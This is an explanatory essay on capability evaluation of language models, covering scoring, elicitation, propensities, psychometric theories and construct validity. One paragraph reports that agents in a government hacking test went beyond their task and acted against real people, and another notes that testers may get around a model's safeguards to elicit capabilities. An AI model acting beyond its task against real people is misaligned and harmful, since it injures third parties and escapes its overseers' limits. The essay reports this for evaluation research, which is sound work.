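# Capability evaluation as a scientific method for understanding AI systems

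## What is capability evaluation, and why is it done?

Capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by giving it tasks and recording how it performs. The systems are now mostly large language models, programs trained on a great deal of human writing that take in text and produce more of it. The tasks range from school arithmetic to breaking into a mock computer network. Developers test their own models this way before release. Governments, universities and companies that want to use the models also test them, often for different reasons. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) defines the wider field of AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating how systems behave and how they affect society, to inform decisions about their use. This definition excludes work that looks inside a model to see how it computes. Evaluators instead draw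 conclusions from how the system responds to inputs they control.

### From one question to a score

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, publishes free software called Inspect for running evaluations. Its *Tutorial* for Inspect includes a sample test of how well a model gives advice on computer security. One question asks how to store passwords safely in the database of a login system. Testers call a single question or task an item. The software adds an instruction to act as a security expert and reply in a few words. The instruction and question together form the prompt, and the model's reply is its output. The item also has a reference answer that the model does not see, which is to use a strong hashing algorithm, such as Argon2 or bcrypt, with salt. Hashing is a one-way scrambling of each password, and salt is random characters mixed in.

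Inspect then scores the answers. A model that replied "Argon2id, unique salt per user" would be correct without matching the reference answer exactly, so Inspect uses a language model to judge whether the two agree. The model under test grades its own answers unless the tester picks another grader. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) advise against self-grading in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, because models tend to favour text they generated themselves. Multiple-choice items avoid the problem, since the software only has to compare letters. The software then averages the marks across all items. A model that gets 41 of 50 items right scores 82%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which indicates how much the score might change with a different sample of similar items.

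The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, so testers often run each item several times and must decide how to combine the results. If a model solves an item on 30% of attempts, its average score on that item is 0.3. If the tester instead counts the item as solved when any of five independent attempts succeeds, the model's chance of full marks is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The average shows how often a user would get a right answer on a single try. The best-of-five score is relevant to a user who is willing to try five times and can recognise a right answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, tells evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to choose the rule that fits what they want to measure and to document it.

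A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which testers give to many systems under the same conditions. A system's score describes its performance on those items, but readers usually want to know something broader, such as whether the system knows computer security. This broader attribute is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of it. Some researchers also fit a statistical model to the scores to estimate an ability, an unobserved quantity that accounts for the pattern of right and wrong answers.

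### The model and the system around it

The password question takes a single call to the model, but other tests need a much more elaborate setup. In a "capture the flag" exercise, Inspect gives the model access to an isolated Linux computer where a short string of text, the flag, is hidden. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. The tutorial's version allows 30 messages and three submissions, and the scorer checks whether the flag appears in the submitted answer.

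Without the surrounding software, the same model could only describe how somebody might look for the flag, so the result reflects both the model and its equipment. Testers call the equipment (tools, prompting procedure, error handling) a scaffold, and a model that works through a task in such a loop an agent. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to describe both the system's identity (its name, version and any further training) and its operating context (its tools, its settings and how much computing it may use). If these details differ, two laboratories can correctly report different scores for what they both call the same model.

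A capability is what a system can do when it is set up and prompted well for the task, which may be much more than it does when first asked. Elicitation is the work of bringing out that performance through better prompts, tools, further training or more computation. A poor result from a badly suited prompt is weak evidence about what the model could do with a better one.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

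A propensity is what a system tends to do, even if it could do otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may find the most productive allocation whenever the staff records omit age and gender. If it favours certain groups when those details are included, its allocations will be unfair and often worse. Making the system more capable would not obviously fix this, because it can already find the most productive allocation.

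Capabilities and propensities also need to be measured differently. In the usual statistical models, more of a capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a very cautious system and a very reckless one will both choose bets badly. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since written rating scales for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, conscientiousness and the need for power.

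A test of what an AI system can do may also produce evidence about what it would do, and vice versa. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking capabilities, to match the tools that a real attacker would have. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. The capability test had thus revealed something about how the agents would behave, and the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened its controls.

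### Three reasons to test

"Capability evaluation" means different things to different people. Burden and colleagues point out that a regulator may want to know whether a system is safe to release, while a company may want to know whether it can take over some office work. They distinguish three motives for evaluation. Comparison means choosing the most suitable of several systems, judging whether a system can assist or replace people, or tracking progress across generations of systems. Understanding means finding out what causes a system's behavior. Assurance means establishing the conditions under which a system works reliably, or a bound on how badly it behaves.

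Biology questions show how much the reason for an evaluation matters. Evaluators use question sets such as GPQA and WMDP to test chatbots' knowledge of biology and chemistry, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Suppose another set has 100 questions that ask for textbook facts and 100 that describe a failed laboratory procedure and ask why it failed. Model A correctly answers 98 of the factual questions and 62 of the troubleshooting questions. Model B correctly answers 76 and 74.

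Model A scores 80% and model B scores 75%. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a 5-point gap is weak grounds for preferring A. A more reliable comparison needs more questions of the right difficulty, since a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help distinguish them. Both models must be scored in the same way, but whether they should get the same prompts depends on the comparison, because a shared prompt may suit one model better. The UK's AI Security Institute has made comparisons of this kind. On cyber tasks, it found that two recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

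The total score is the least informative number for someone who wants to understand the models. Model A is far better at recall than at troubleshooting, while B is about equally good at both. A may fail at troubleshooting because it lacks some fact about the procedure, or because it has the fact and reasons badly from it. To find out which, the tester can write each troubleshooting question in two versions, one of which supplies the relevant fact in the prompt. If A's success rate rises sharply on that version, missing knowledge was probably the problem; if it doesn't change, poor reasoning is the more likely cause. This design needs no second model. Very easy questions are also useful in it, because they help the tester find the difficulty at which performance starts to fall.

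An evaluator seeking assurance would instead begin with a particular harm, such as a novice getting help to make a dangerous pathogen. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the steps. The tester maps the path from capability to harm, picks questions that cover the path, and words the prompts as an inexperienced person would. The tester then tries hard to elicit the capability, which may include getting around the model's safeguards. A low score would be reassuring only to the extent that nobody could have elicited a higher one. The institute also aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. Here, A's average of 80% matters much less than whether its 62 troubleshooting successes include the steps at which a novice would otherwise get stuck, and a best-of-several-attempts score may be more informative than a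 mean. The questions still cover only part of the risk. CSET notes that a correct answer does not show whether the same information was easy to find online, so some evaluators also run uplift studies, which compare people with and without access to a model.

### Six paradigms

Burden and colleagues collected more than 125 papers to see how researchers divide their effort. They coded each paper for its goals, methods and research culture, and sorted the papers into six groups, which they call paradigms.

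| Paradigm | Papers | Share | What researchers typically do | Usual motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | 57% | Give many systems the same tasks and compare average performance | Comparison |
| Evals | 13 | 10% | Search for unsafe behaviour or dangerous capabilities, often by adversarial probing | Assurance, understanding |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | 12% | Infer underlying abilities or traits from patterns of responses | Understanding |
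| Exploratory | 18 | 14% | Design tasks to check a hypothesis about how a system behaves | Understanding |
| Real-world impact | 4 | 3.2% | Measure what changes when people use a system | Comparison |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 10 | 7.9% | Seek bounds or guarantees on performance, with methods from software verification | Assurance |

The counts add up to 132 because a few papers belong to more than one paradigm. "Evals" is a narrower term here than in everyday use, where people apply it to almost any test of a model.

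Two of the paradigms, exploratory and construct-oriented evaluation, are devoted mainly to understanding. An exploratory study starts from a hunch about one behaviour. The survey's example is a paper on the "reversal curse", which found that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that B is A. Construct-oriented work starts from a theory of some ability and aims to measure how much of it a system has. One example applies the methods of educational testing to language models' answers to eighth-grade mathematics questions. Together the two paradigms make up about a quarter of the collection, less than half the share of benchmarking.

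That ratio describes the collection fairly but is a poor estimate for the whole literature, because Burden and colleagues did not choose papers at random. They favoured work from the previous five years, kept some older papers that remain in wide use, and deliberately looked for studies unlike one another. They warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented because of trends in the field, particularly the focus on language models. But looking for variety would tend to have the opposite effect, since it favours rare kinds of work over additional benchmarks. They also acknowledge that raters can disagree about how to classify a paper.

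### From shared tasks to government institutes

Burden and colleagues trace benchmarking to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, under which research groups worked on the same problem with the same data and scoring rule. Well-known benchmarks that followed this approach include ImageNet for recognising images (2009), the Arcade Learning Environment for playing video games (2013) and MMLU for academic knowledge (2021). The evals paradigm developed later, largely in response to the risks of language models. Researchers published work on red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to provoke harmful outputs, in 2022. In 2023 they proposed tests for "dangerous capabilities" and examined whether models could copy themselves. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A network of such bodies formed in November 2024 and now includes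 nine countries and the European Union. It has also replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science". Common methods have developed more slowly. NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments in early 2026 on a draft guide to benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In August 2026 Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that the US government had settled the details of voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking capabilities. The British institute also depends on developers' consent, since it cannot legally require them to share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the White House asked the leading US developers in September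 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days.

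## What does it mean to say that a model has a capability?

A model can give the right sum without adding, and a model that can add may give a wrong sum because the question was badly worded. Philosophers have long faced the same problem with people and objects. Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities*, treat a capability as a disposition whose exercise somebody has an interest in, such as a car's responding well on ice. There is a standard counterexample to the obvious way of defining a disposition, which is with a conditional such as "a cup is fragile if it would break when struck". *Extended Intelligence* (2022) describes someone who hates styrofoam and destroys a styrofoam cup whenever anybody strikes it, so the cup would break when struck even though it isn't fragile.

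In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model can do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They offer this as an improvement on the working view they attribute to machine learning researchers, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions.

The working view rightly requires reliability, since a program that picks words at random will eventually print a correct proof, and nobody would say that it can prove theorems. It also rightly allows for failures caused by a bad setup. But it counts some coincidental successes as capabilities. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever she asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. Harding and Sharadin also give real cases, such as BERT, an early language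 model. BERT scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using crude rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote test items on which those rules gave the wrong answer.

### "Trying" without a mind

Harding and Sharadin say that a model tries to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output. This use of "trying" doesn't imply that language models have intentions. They propose a behavioural test with two parts. The output must change when the tester changes something that matters to X, and it must stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording the request as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model told to say 57 fails the first part. A model told to pick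 a random number between 50 and 60, which happens to pick 57, fails the second. A model whose sums are always one too high still counts as trying to add, because passing doesn't require a right answer.

To evaluate a model this way, the tester writes many questions and runs them under several sets of conditions. She discards the outputs that fail a test, fixed in advance, of whether the model was trying. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability. The model lacks the capability if no such conditions exist, which is much harder to show because nobody can run every possible setup.

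Discarding outputs that change when a question is reworded can also make a model that adds unreliably look perfect. Suppose a model answers 57 to one phrasing of an addition question and 56 to another. The tester discards both answers and is left with only the questions on which the model was stable. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about a capability claim when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions, which helps if the tester reports how many outputs she discarded. They also concede that in some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, and that no behavioural test can separate two capabilities that always produce the same outputs. For those cases they would look inside the model.

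### What belongs to the model

A language model is built around a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every token that could come next. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with this function, which depends only on the architecture and the parameters (the numbers set during training). They treat everything else as background conditions: the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, the prompt, and any hidden instructions or content filter.

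They admit that what counts as part of the model is largely a convention, and suggest that it can sensibly include whatever stays fixed across all evaluations. On that principle, a regulator who tests a finished chatbot with filters she cannot switch off is evaluating a different system from an engineer who has the parameters. If the filters blocked every harmful output, the underlying model would still have the general ability to write such things, but would lack it in that deployment.

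Training a model to refuse changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer, mostly makes it less likely to try to write things like hate speech, but leaves intact its ability to succeed if it does try. If such training worked so well that no prompt ever got the model to try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin address this problem with an idea from the philosophy of action. To be capable of X, the model must have some action practically available to it such that, if it tried that action, it would typically do X. They measure availability by how likely the model is to produce an output that counts as the action. This solves the problem, but it makes the definition of capability depend partly on propensity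 again.

The line between the model and its conditions matters most when testers compare models. HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks, deliberately gives every model the same prompts. A shared prompt can favour one model, so Harding and Sharadin propose that testers instead look for the conditions in which each model does best. The test for trying rules out prompts that give away the answer. HELM treats prompts as part of how users behave, which seems right for a company whose staff will type ordinary questions. Searching for the best prompt can also be unfair if testers search more patiently for one model than for another.

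### Success only after further training

A model may fail at a task with every prompt but succeed after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Harding and Sharadin hold that fine-tuning produces a new model, since it differs from ordinary training only in degree, so the old model doesn't automatically have the new one's abilities. But they add that if the fine-tuning took very little computation, its success is indirect evidence that the old model already had the ability.

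Experiments on reinforcement learning challenge that second idea. In these experiments, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training while varying the number of tries per problem. With one try, the trained models solved more problems. With tens or hundreds of tries, the "base" models, which hadn't had this training, solved more. On one mathematics benchmark, a large base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in another problem set, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 questions.

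*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Over repeated tries, the base model solved them 23.5% of the time, and it solved each one at least once within 64 tries. In a related model, much of the early gain came from putting answers into the format that the grader required, but a further 2,000 training steps improved its reasoning, raising accuracy with formatting ignored from 30% to 41%.

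With a success rate of one in four, those base models don't solve the problems reliably, but they may still have the capability. How answers are sampled and chosen is a background condition, so using a majority vote over 64 tries doesn't make it a different model. If voting makes the model reliable, it had the capability all along. One right answer among the 64 isn't enough to show this, because the majority vote might select a wrong answer.

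In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a much clearer case of a model acquiring a capability. They based programming puzzles on an old Flash game about sorting robots and wrote a new syntax for them that no model could have seen. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters never succeeded in 128 tries per puzzle. Ordinary reinforcement learning stalled because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts fully succeeded. The rate then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family.

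The original model lacked this capability on any reasonable reading. Yet a few hundred training steps are almost certainly a tiny fraction of the model's original training, so success after a little tuning is weaker evidence of a prior ability than Harding and Sharadin suggest. According to the summary of the debate in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training makes a model better at selecting correct answers to problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this new behaviour can arise because training on simple steps the model can manage lets it chain them into solutions it could not produce before.

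Some researchers make further training part of the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that one family of models can look better than another just because it had more practice on test-like tasks. So Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same fine-tuning for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models, measured by Kendall's τ (which runs from −1 to 1), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ordered a typical pair of models the same way 88% of the time, up from 76%.

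In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared models with only one labelled example and practice on the unlabelled questions. This nearly eliminated a 27-point average gap between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, although models trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" kept an advantage. By Harding and Sharadin's rule, these experiments compare new models rather than the ones the testers started with. Zhang and colleagues call what such experiments measure "potential", which is the right quantity for someone who intends to adapt a model but not for someone who will use it unchanged.

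### From a verdict to a number

The conditional analysis treats having a capability as a yes-or-no matter, but doesn't specify how reliably a model must succeed to have it. Statistical theories of testing instead measure capability as a quantity. In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that anyone who reads a benchmark score as evidence of capability has assumed such a theory, usually without saying so. They describe several of these theories from psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental attributes.

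**Classical test theory** is the simplest, and nearly all benchmark reports assume it:

observed score = true score + error

A model's capability is just its expected score, or true score, on questions of a given kind. The estimate of it is the model's average score on the test items, with every item counting equally. The error in this estimate averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true score.

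**Item response theory** separates the test-taker from the test. It estimates a hidden ability, which is what Romero-Alvarado and colleagues take a capability to be. (Whether any such thing exists is a further question.) In the one-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

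When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and P is 1/2. Suppose model A gets 50% on items that all have difficulty 0, and model B gets 50% on items that all have difficulty 2. Classical test theory gives them the same score. Item response theory estimates each model's ability as the value that would make 50% the expected result, which is 0 for A and 2 for B. It also predicts that A would get 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%, on the harder items and that B would get about 88% on the easier ones. With 100 items in each set, the standard error of each ability estimate is 0.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

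The example takes the difficulties as given. In practice, evaluators estimate them from the answers of many models. The two sets must share some items, or some models must answer both, because otherwise evaluators could not know that the second set is harder. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every prediction unchanged. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) makes this point about scales for hidden quantities in general. Jo and Wilson fix the scale by assuming that abilities across the tested models average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so an ability of 2 means two standard deviations above the average of those models. One way to avoid this dependence on the tested models is to rate the demands of each item directly on a fixed scale.

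If all the models answer the same items, the one-parameter version ranks them exactly as the raw score does. The two-parameter version need not. It gives each item a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply success depends on ability:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(a × ability − difficulty)))

Two models with equal accuracy can then get different ability estimates, because a success on a highly discriminating item counts for more. The equation can also include several abilities, each with its own weight. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) takes the simpler approach of fitting separate two-parameter models for knowledge and reasoning, and it estimates each AI model's ability in each of eight test environments.

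**Cognitive diagnostic models** replace the sliding scale with a list of skills that a test-taker has or hasn't mastered. The evaluator first writes down which skills each item needs. Jo and Wilson's example is 3 + 4 − 1, which needs addition and subtraction. Then:

P(correct) = 1 − slip, if the test-taker has the required skills
P(correct) = guess, if not

The slip probability covers careless errors, and the guess probability covers luck and shortcuts. With a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, a model with both skills gets 90% of the items that need both right, and a model that can only add gets 20%. On a test where half the items need only addition and half need both skills, the second model would average 55%. That single score would hide the difference between its 90% on the addition items and its 20% on the rest. Another version, for items that can be solved in several ways, requires only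 one of the listed skills.

**Bayesian network skill models** add links between the skills, so that evidence about one skill also changes the estimate for another. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is 50% likely to have mastered multiplication. She thinks it is 60% likely to have mastered long division if it has mastered multiplication and 5% likely if it hasn't, which makes long division about 33% likely overall. The model then answers one multiplication item correctly. With the same slip and guess rates, the probability that it has mastered multiplication rises to 82%, and the probability for long division rises to 50%, even though it hasn't been given a division problem. These links make testing more efficient only if the evaluator has the prerequisites right, and abilities that go together in schoolchildren may not go together in a language model.

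### Errors that do not average out

In all these theories, whatever ability and item do not explain is luck, independent from one item to the next. That is a tolerable assumption about people. A student misreads one question, guesses well on another, and over a long test the accidents roughly cancel. Jo and Wilson argue that it fails for AI systems, and write a model's result on item i as:

result = true score + s(phrasing) + r(settings) + g(context) + … + random error

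The settings include temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and the context includes hidden instructions and earlier conversation. The added terms are systematic shifts. If a certain style of question lowers a model's score by 6 points, it will lower it by about 6 points again tomorrow, and 10,000 more questions in the same style will only make the tester more confident in a score that is 6 points too low. Benchmarks are prone to this error because the same few people usually write all the questions, with one wording for each.

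Jo and Wilson's remedy is to test several rewordings of each question and average the results. This recovers the true score only if the effect of phrasing averages zero over all the natural ways to ask, and nobody knows the full range of those. The remedy is also hard to reconcile with the conditional analysis. If a model gets 90% with one phrasing and 50% with each of nine others, Harding and Sharadin would look to the best phrasing and credit the model with whatever 90% reliability amounts to. For Jo and Wilson, the true score is the average, 54%. The 90% figure is closer to what the model can do for someone who knows how to ask, and the 54% figure is closer to what an ordinary user would get.

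### Seven models under four theories

To see how much the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight tasks. Four were simple word tasks, such as finding a rhyme or the longer of two words. The other four were judging causes, recommending films, checking the logic of arguments and spotting sarcasm. They asked each question in its original wording and in 20 variants.

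Changing only the wording shifted average accuracy by as much as 15 points, in no consistent direction. On the rhyming task, one Llama model scored lower with the original wording than its average over the variants, while a Qwen model scored higher. On causal judgement, the original wording put a smaller Qwen model ahead of the 7-billion-parameter one and the smaller of two Gemma models ahead of the larger. The variants reversed both results. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and its mini version, the shifts were roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendation and somewhat larger on graduate-level science questions.

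Some of this sensitivity to wording may come from how answers are marked. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that fixed rules for extracting answers exaggerate the effect of prompts, since a rule can miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Across different prompts, the rankings of four open models had an average correlation of 0.31 under such rules and 0.92 when a language model did the marking. Jo and Wilson used rules, reasoning that answers to multiple-choice questions are easy to extract. But *Flaw or Artifact?* also included multiple-choice benchmarks, so Jo and Wilson's figures for sensitivity to wording could be too high.

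Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. Item response theory separated them more clearly and needed fewer questions, because the procedure chose the most informative question for each model at each step. Under item response theory, equal accuracy on two tasks did not always mean equal estimated ability. One Qwen model was as accurate on sarcasm as on a task about word categories, but its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because the category questions were harder. Difficulty was estimated from the seven models' answers, so it is relative to those models.

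The two skill-based theories differed most on social reasoning. The evaluated models did badly at recommending films, and the cognitive diagnostic model could explain this only through low estimates of their social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included a skill called world knowledge, which could explain much of the poor performance, so its estimates of the same models' social reasoning were markedly higher. The difference shows that a statement like "this model is weak at social reasoning" can depend heavily on which other skills the evaluator included. It is not a clean comparison of the two theories, because the researchers gave the network skills that the other model lacked. The experiment could not show which estimate was correct, and Jo and Wilson do not claim that any of the theories is the right one.

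### Benchmarks as engineering tools

Many engineers would say that this asks too much of a benchmark. They need a number that is quick and cheap to compute, that everybody computes in the same way, and that roughly tracks usefulness, so they can tell whether yesterday's change helped. On this view, they don't need to define exactly what it measures. Jo and Wilson accept this use as legitimate, but reply that it still commits engineers to assumptions about which variation matters and which is noise, and that stating these assumptions need not slow anyone down. Stating them matters most when other people later quote the score as a fact about what AI can do.

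The objection holds up well when an engineer compares two versions of one model on the exact task customers will use it for. It is weaker for comparisons between different models. The causal judgement result came from an ordinary leaderboard comparison, in which every model answered the same questions from one benchmark, and rewording alone reversed it. Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to report what a higher score is supposed to mean, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory. An engineer in a hurry could skip the task structure and the alternative theory, but by reporting the sources of variation she would have seen that the wording might matter.

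## When does a test measure the capability it is named after?

BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. One of its items says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The choices are Maria, John and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the passage doesn't say. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or may just be bad at noticing what a text leaves out. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy is closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. BBQ often provides the only bias result that developers report when they release a commercial model.

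Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about what it takes to show that a test measures the attribute it is named after. Researchers now disagree about which of three accounts from that debate to apply to AI.

### Three accounts of validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discuss attributes that have no agreed measure. They imagine a questionnaire whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But a psychologist who says the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims. This pattern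 would be expected if the questionnaire measured anxiety, but not if it measured ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs to each other and to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so people with different networks can't validate a test together. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't.

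On this account validity comes in degrees, and a tester can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the creativity test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36% of the variance is relevant. The relevant share would then be between 36% and 84%.

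Samuel Messick and, later, Michael Kane evaluated the conclusions people draw from a test rather than the test itself. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) describes this inferential account, in which evidence must support each step from a score to its interpretation and use, and notes that Messick included the ethical consequences of the use. A school that picks a tutoring model by its score on algebra problems assumes that the marking was right, that the problems represent the syllabus, and that a model that solves them can also explain them. The score might be adequate evidence for choosing between two models but much too weak to justify letting either of them teach.

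*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a causal account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise. Borsboom and his co-authors want validation research to study the process that leads from attribute to score, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes. A reasoning test could show every correlation that a theory predicts and still be invalid on their account, if test-takers have no attribute that corresponds to the word "reasoning".

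### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben argues that researchers who study language models should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People who read that a model can reason understand the word as they would if it described a person, and they expect related abilities to come with it. A benchmark for reasoning therefore needs an account of what "reasoning" means.
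2. The causal account demands too much. It is unclear what it would be for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning, and the burden of proof lies with whoever asserts it.
3. The inferential account avoids that demand but gives little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network underneath them.
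4. The network account gives the word a meaning without assuming anything about the model's insides.
5. So it is the best foundation available at present.

To show what this involves, Freiesleben borrows a three-level network from human psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of cognitive abilities. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism or planning several steps ahead. The middle level consists of broad capabilities, including reasoning and working memory, and the top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations among these capabilities. Reasoning is a weighted combination of its tasks, so no single set of puzzles can represent it.

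A benchmark developer would build and check a separate test for each task, then average the results into a reasoning score. The developer would then check whether, across many models, that score rises with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence, as the network predicts. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models do very well at reasoning and very badly at working memory. If so, either the tests are poor or the human network doesn't fit models. No rule decides which, because a failed prediction counts only against the whole set of assumptions behind it. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That seems fair for now, but a researcher who always blamed the benchmark could never learn that the theory was wrong. Cronbach and Meehl would also reject this practice, because they hold that nobody can maintain a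 claim about a test despite repeated negative results.

### What the rival accounts can reply

Borsboom answers that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that they are at least necessary, since real causal structure would produce them. He adds that even without such structure, a good match between theory and data partly justifies using psychological vocabulary. Borsboom's objection is stronger for models than for people, because models differ enormously in size and larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. Reasoning and working memory would probably correlate across a mixed set of models even if the two had no special connection, so a theory that predicts this correlation can easily pass that check. The predicted lack of correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence is a harder check, but a theory might fail it because of differences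 in model size rather than anything about reasoning.

Freiesleben grants that interpretability research, which looks for the mechanisms inside a model, partly supports the causal account. Researchers have found mechanisms for facts about Paris, the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but he is unconvinced that they have found anything similar for complex capabilities. The causal account may therefore already be usable for addition, because a researcher can disturb the mechanism and see whether sums go wrong. To use it for reasoning, she would have to find something on which many different reasoning tasks depend, and show that weakening it lowers scores on those tasks but not on, say, factual recall. A mechanism found in one model would not be enough to compare models, because the causal account is also about variation in scores. She would need to show that this same thing differs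 between strong and weak reasoners. Freiesleben's argument does not rule out such a discovery, and he presents his preference as one for current research.

Researchers can also get causal evidence without looking inside the model. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, point out that researchers can reorder the answer options for the same model, or give several models equal practice on a task, and observe the effect. Psychologists can rarely do this with people. Such experiments are better at ruling out an explanation of a score than at confirming one. If reordering the options changes the score, something other than reasoning is affecting it, but a stable score could have many causes.

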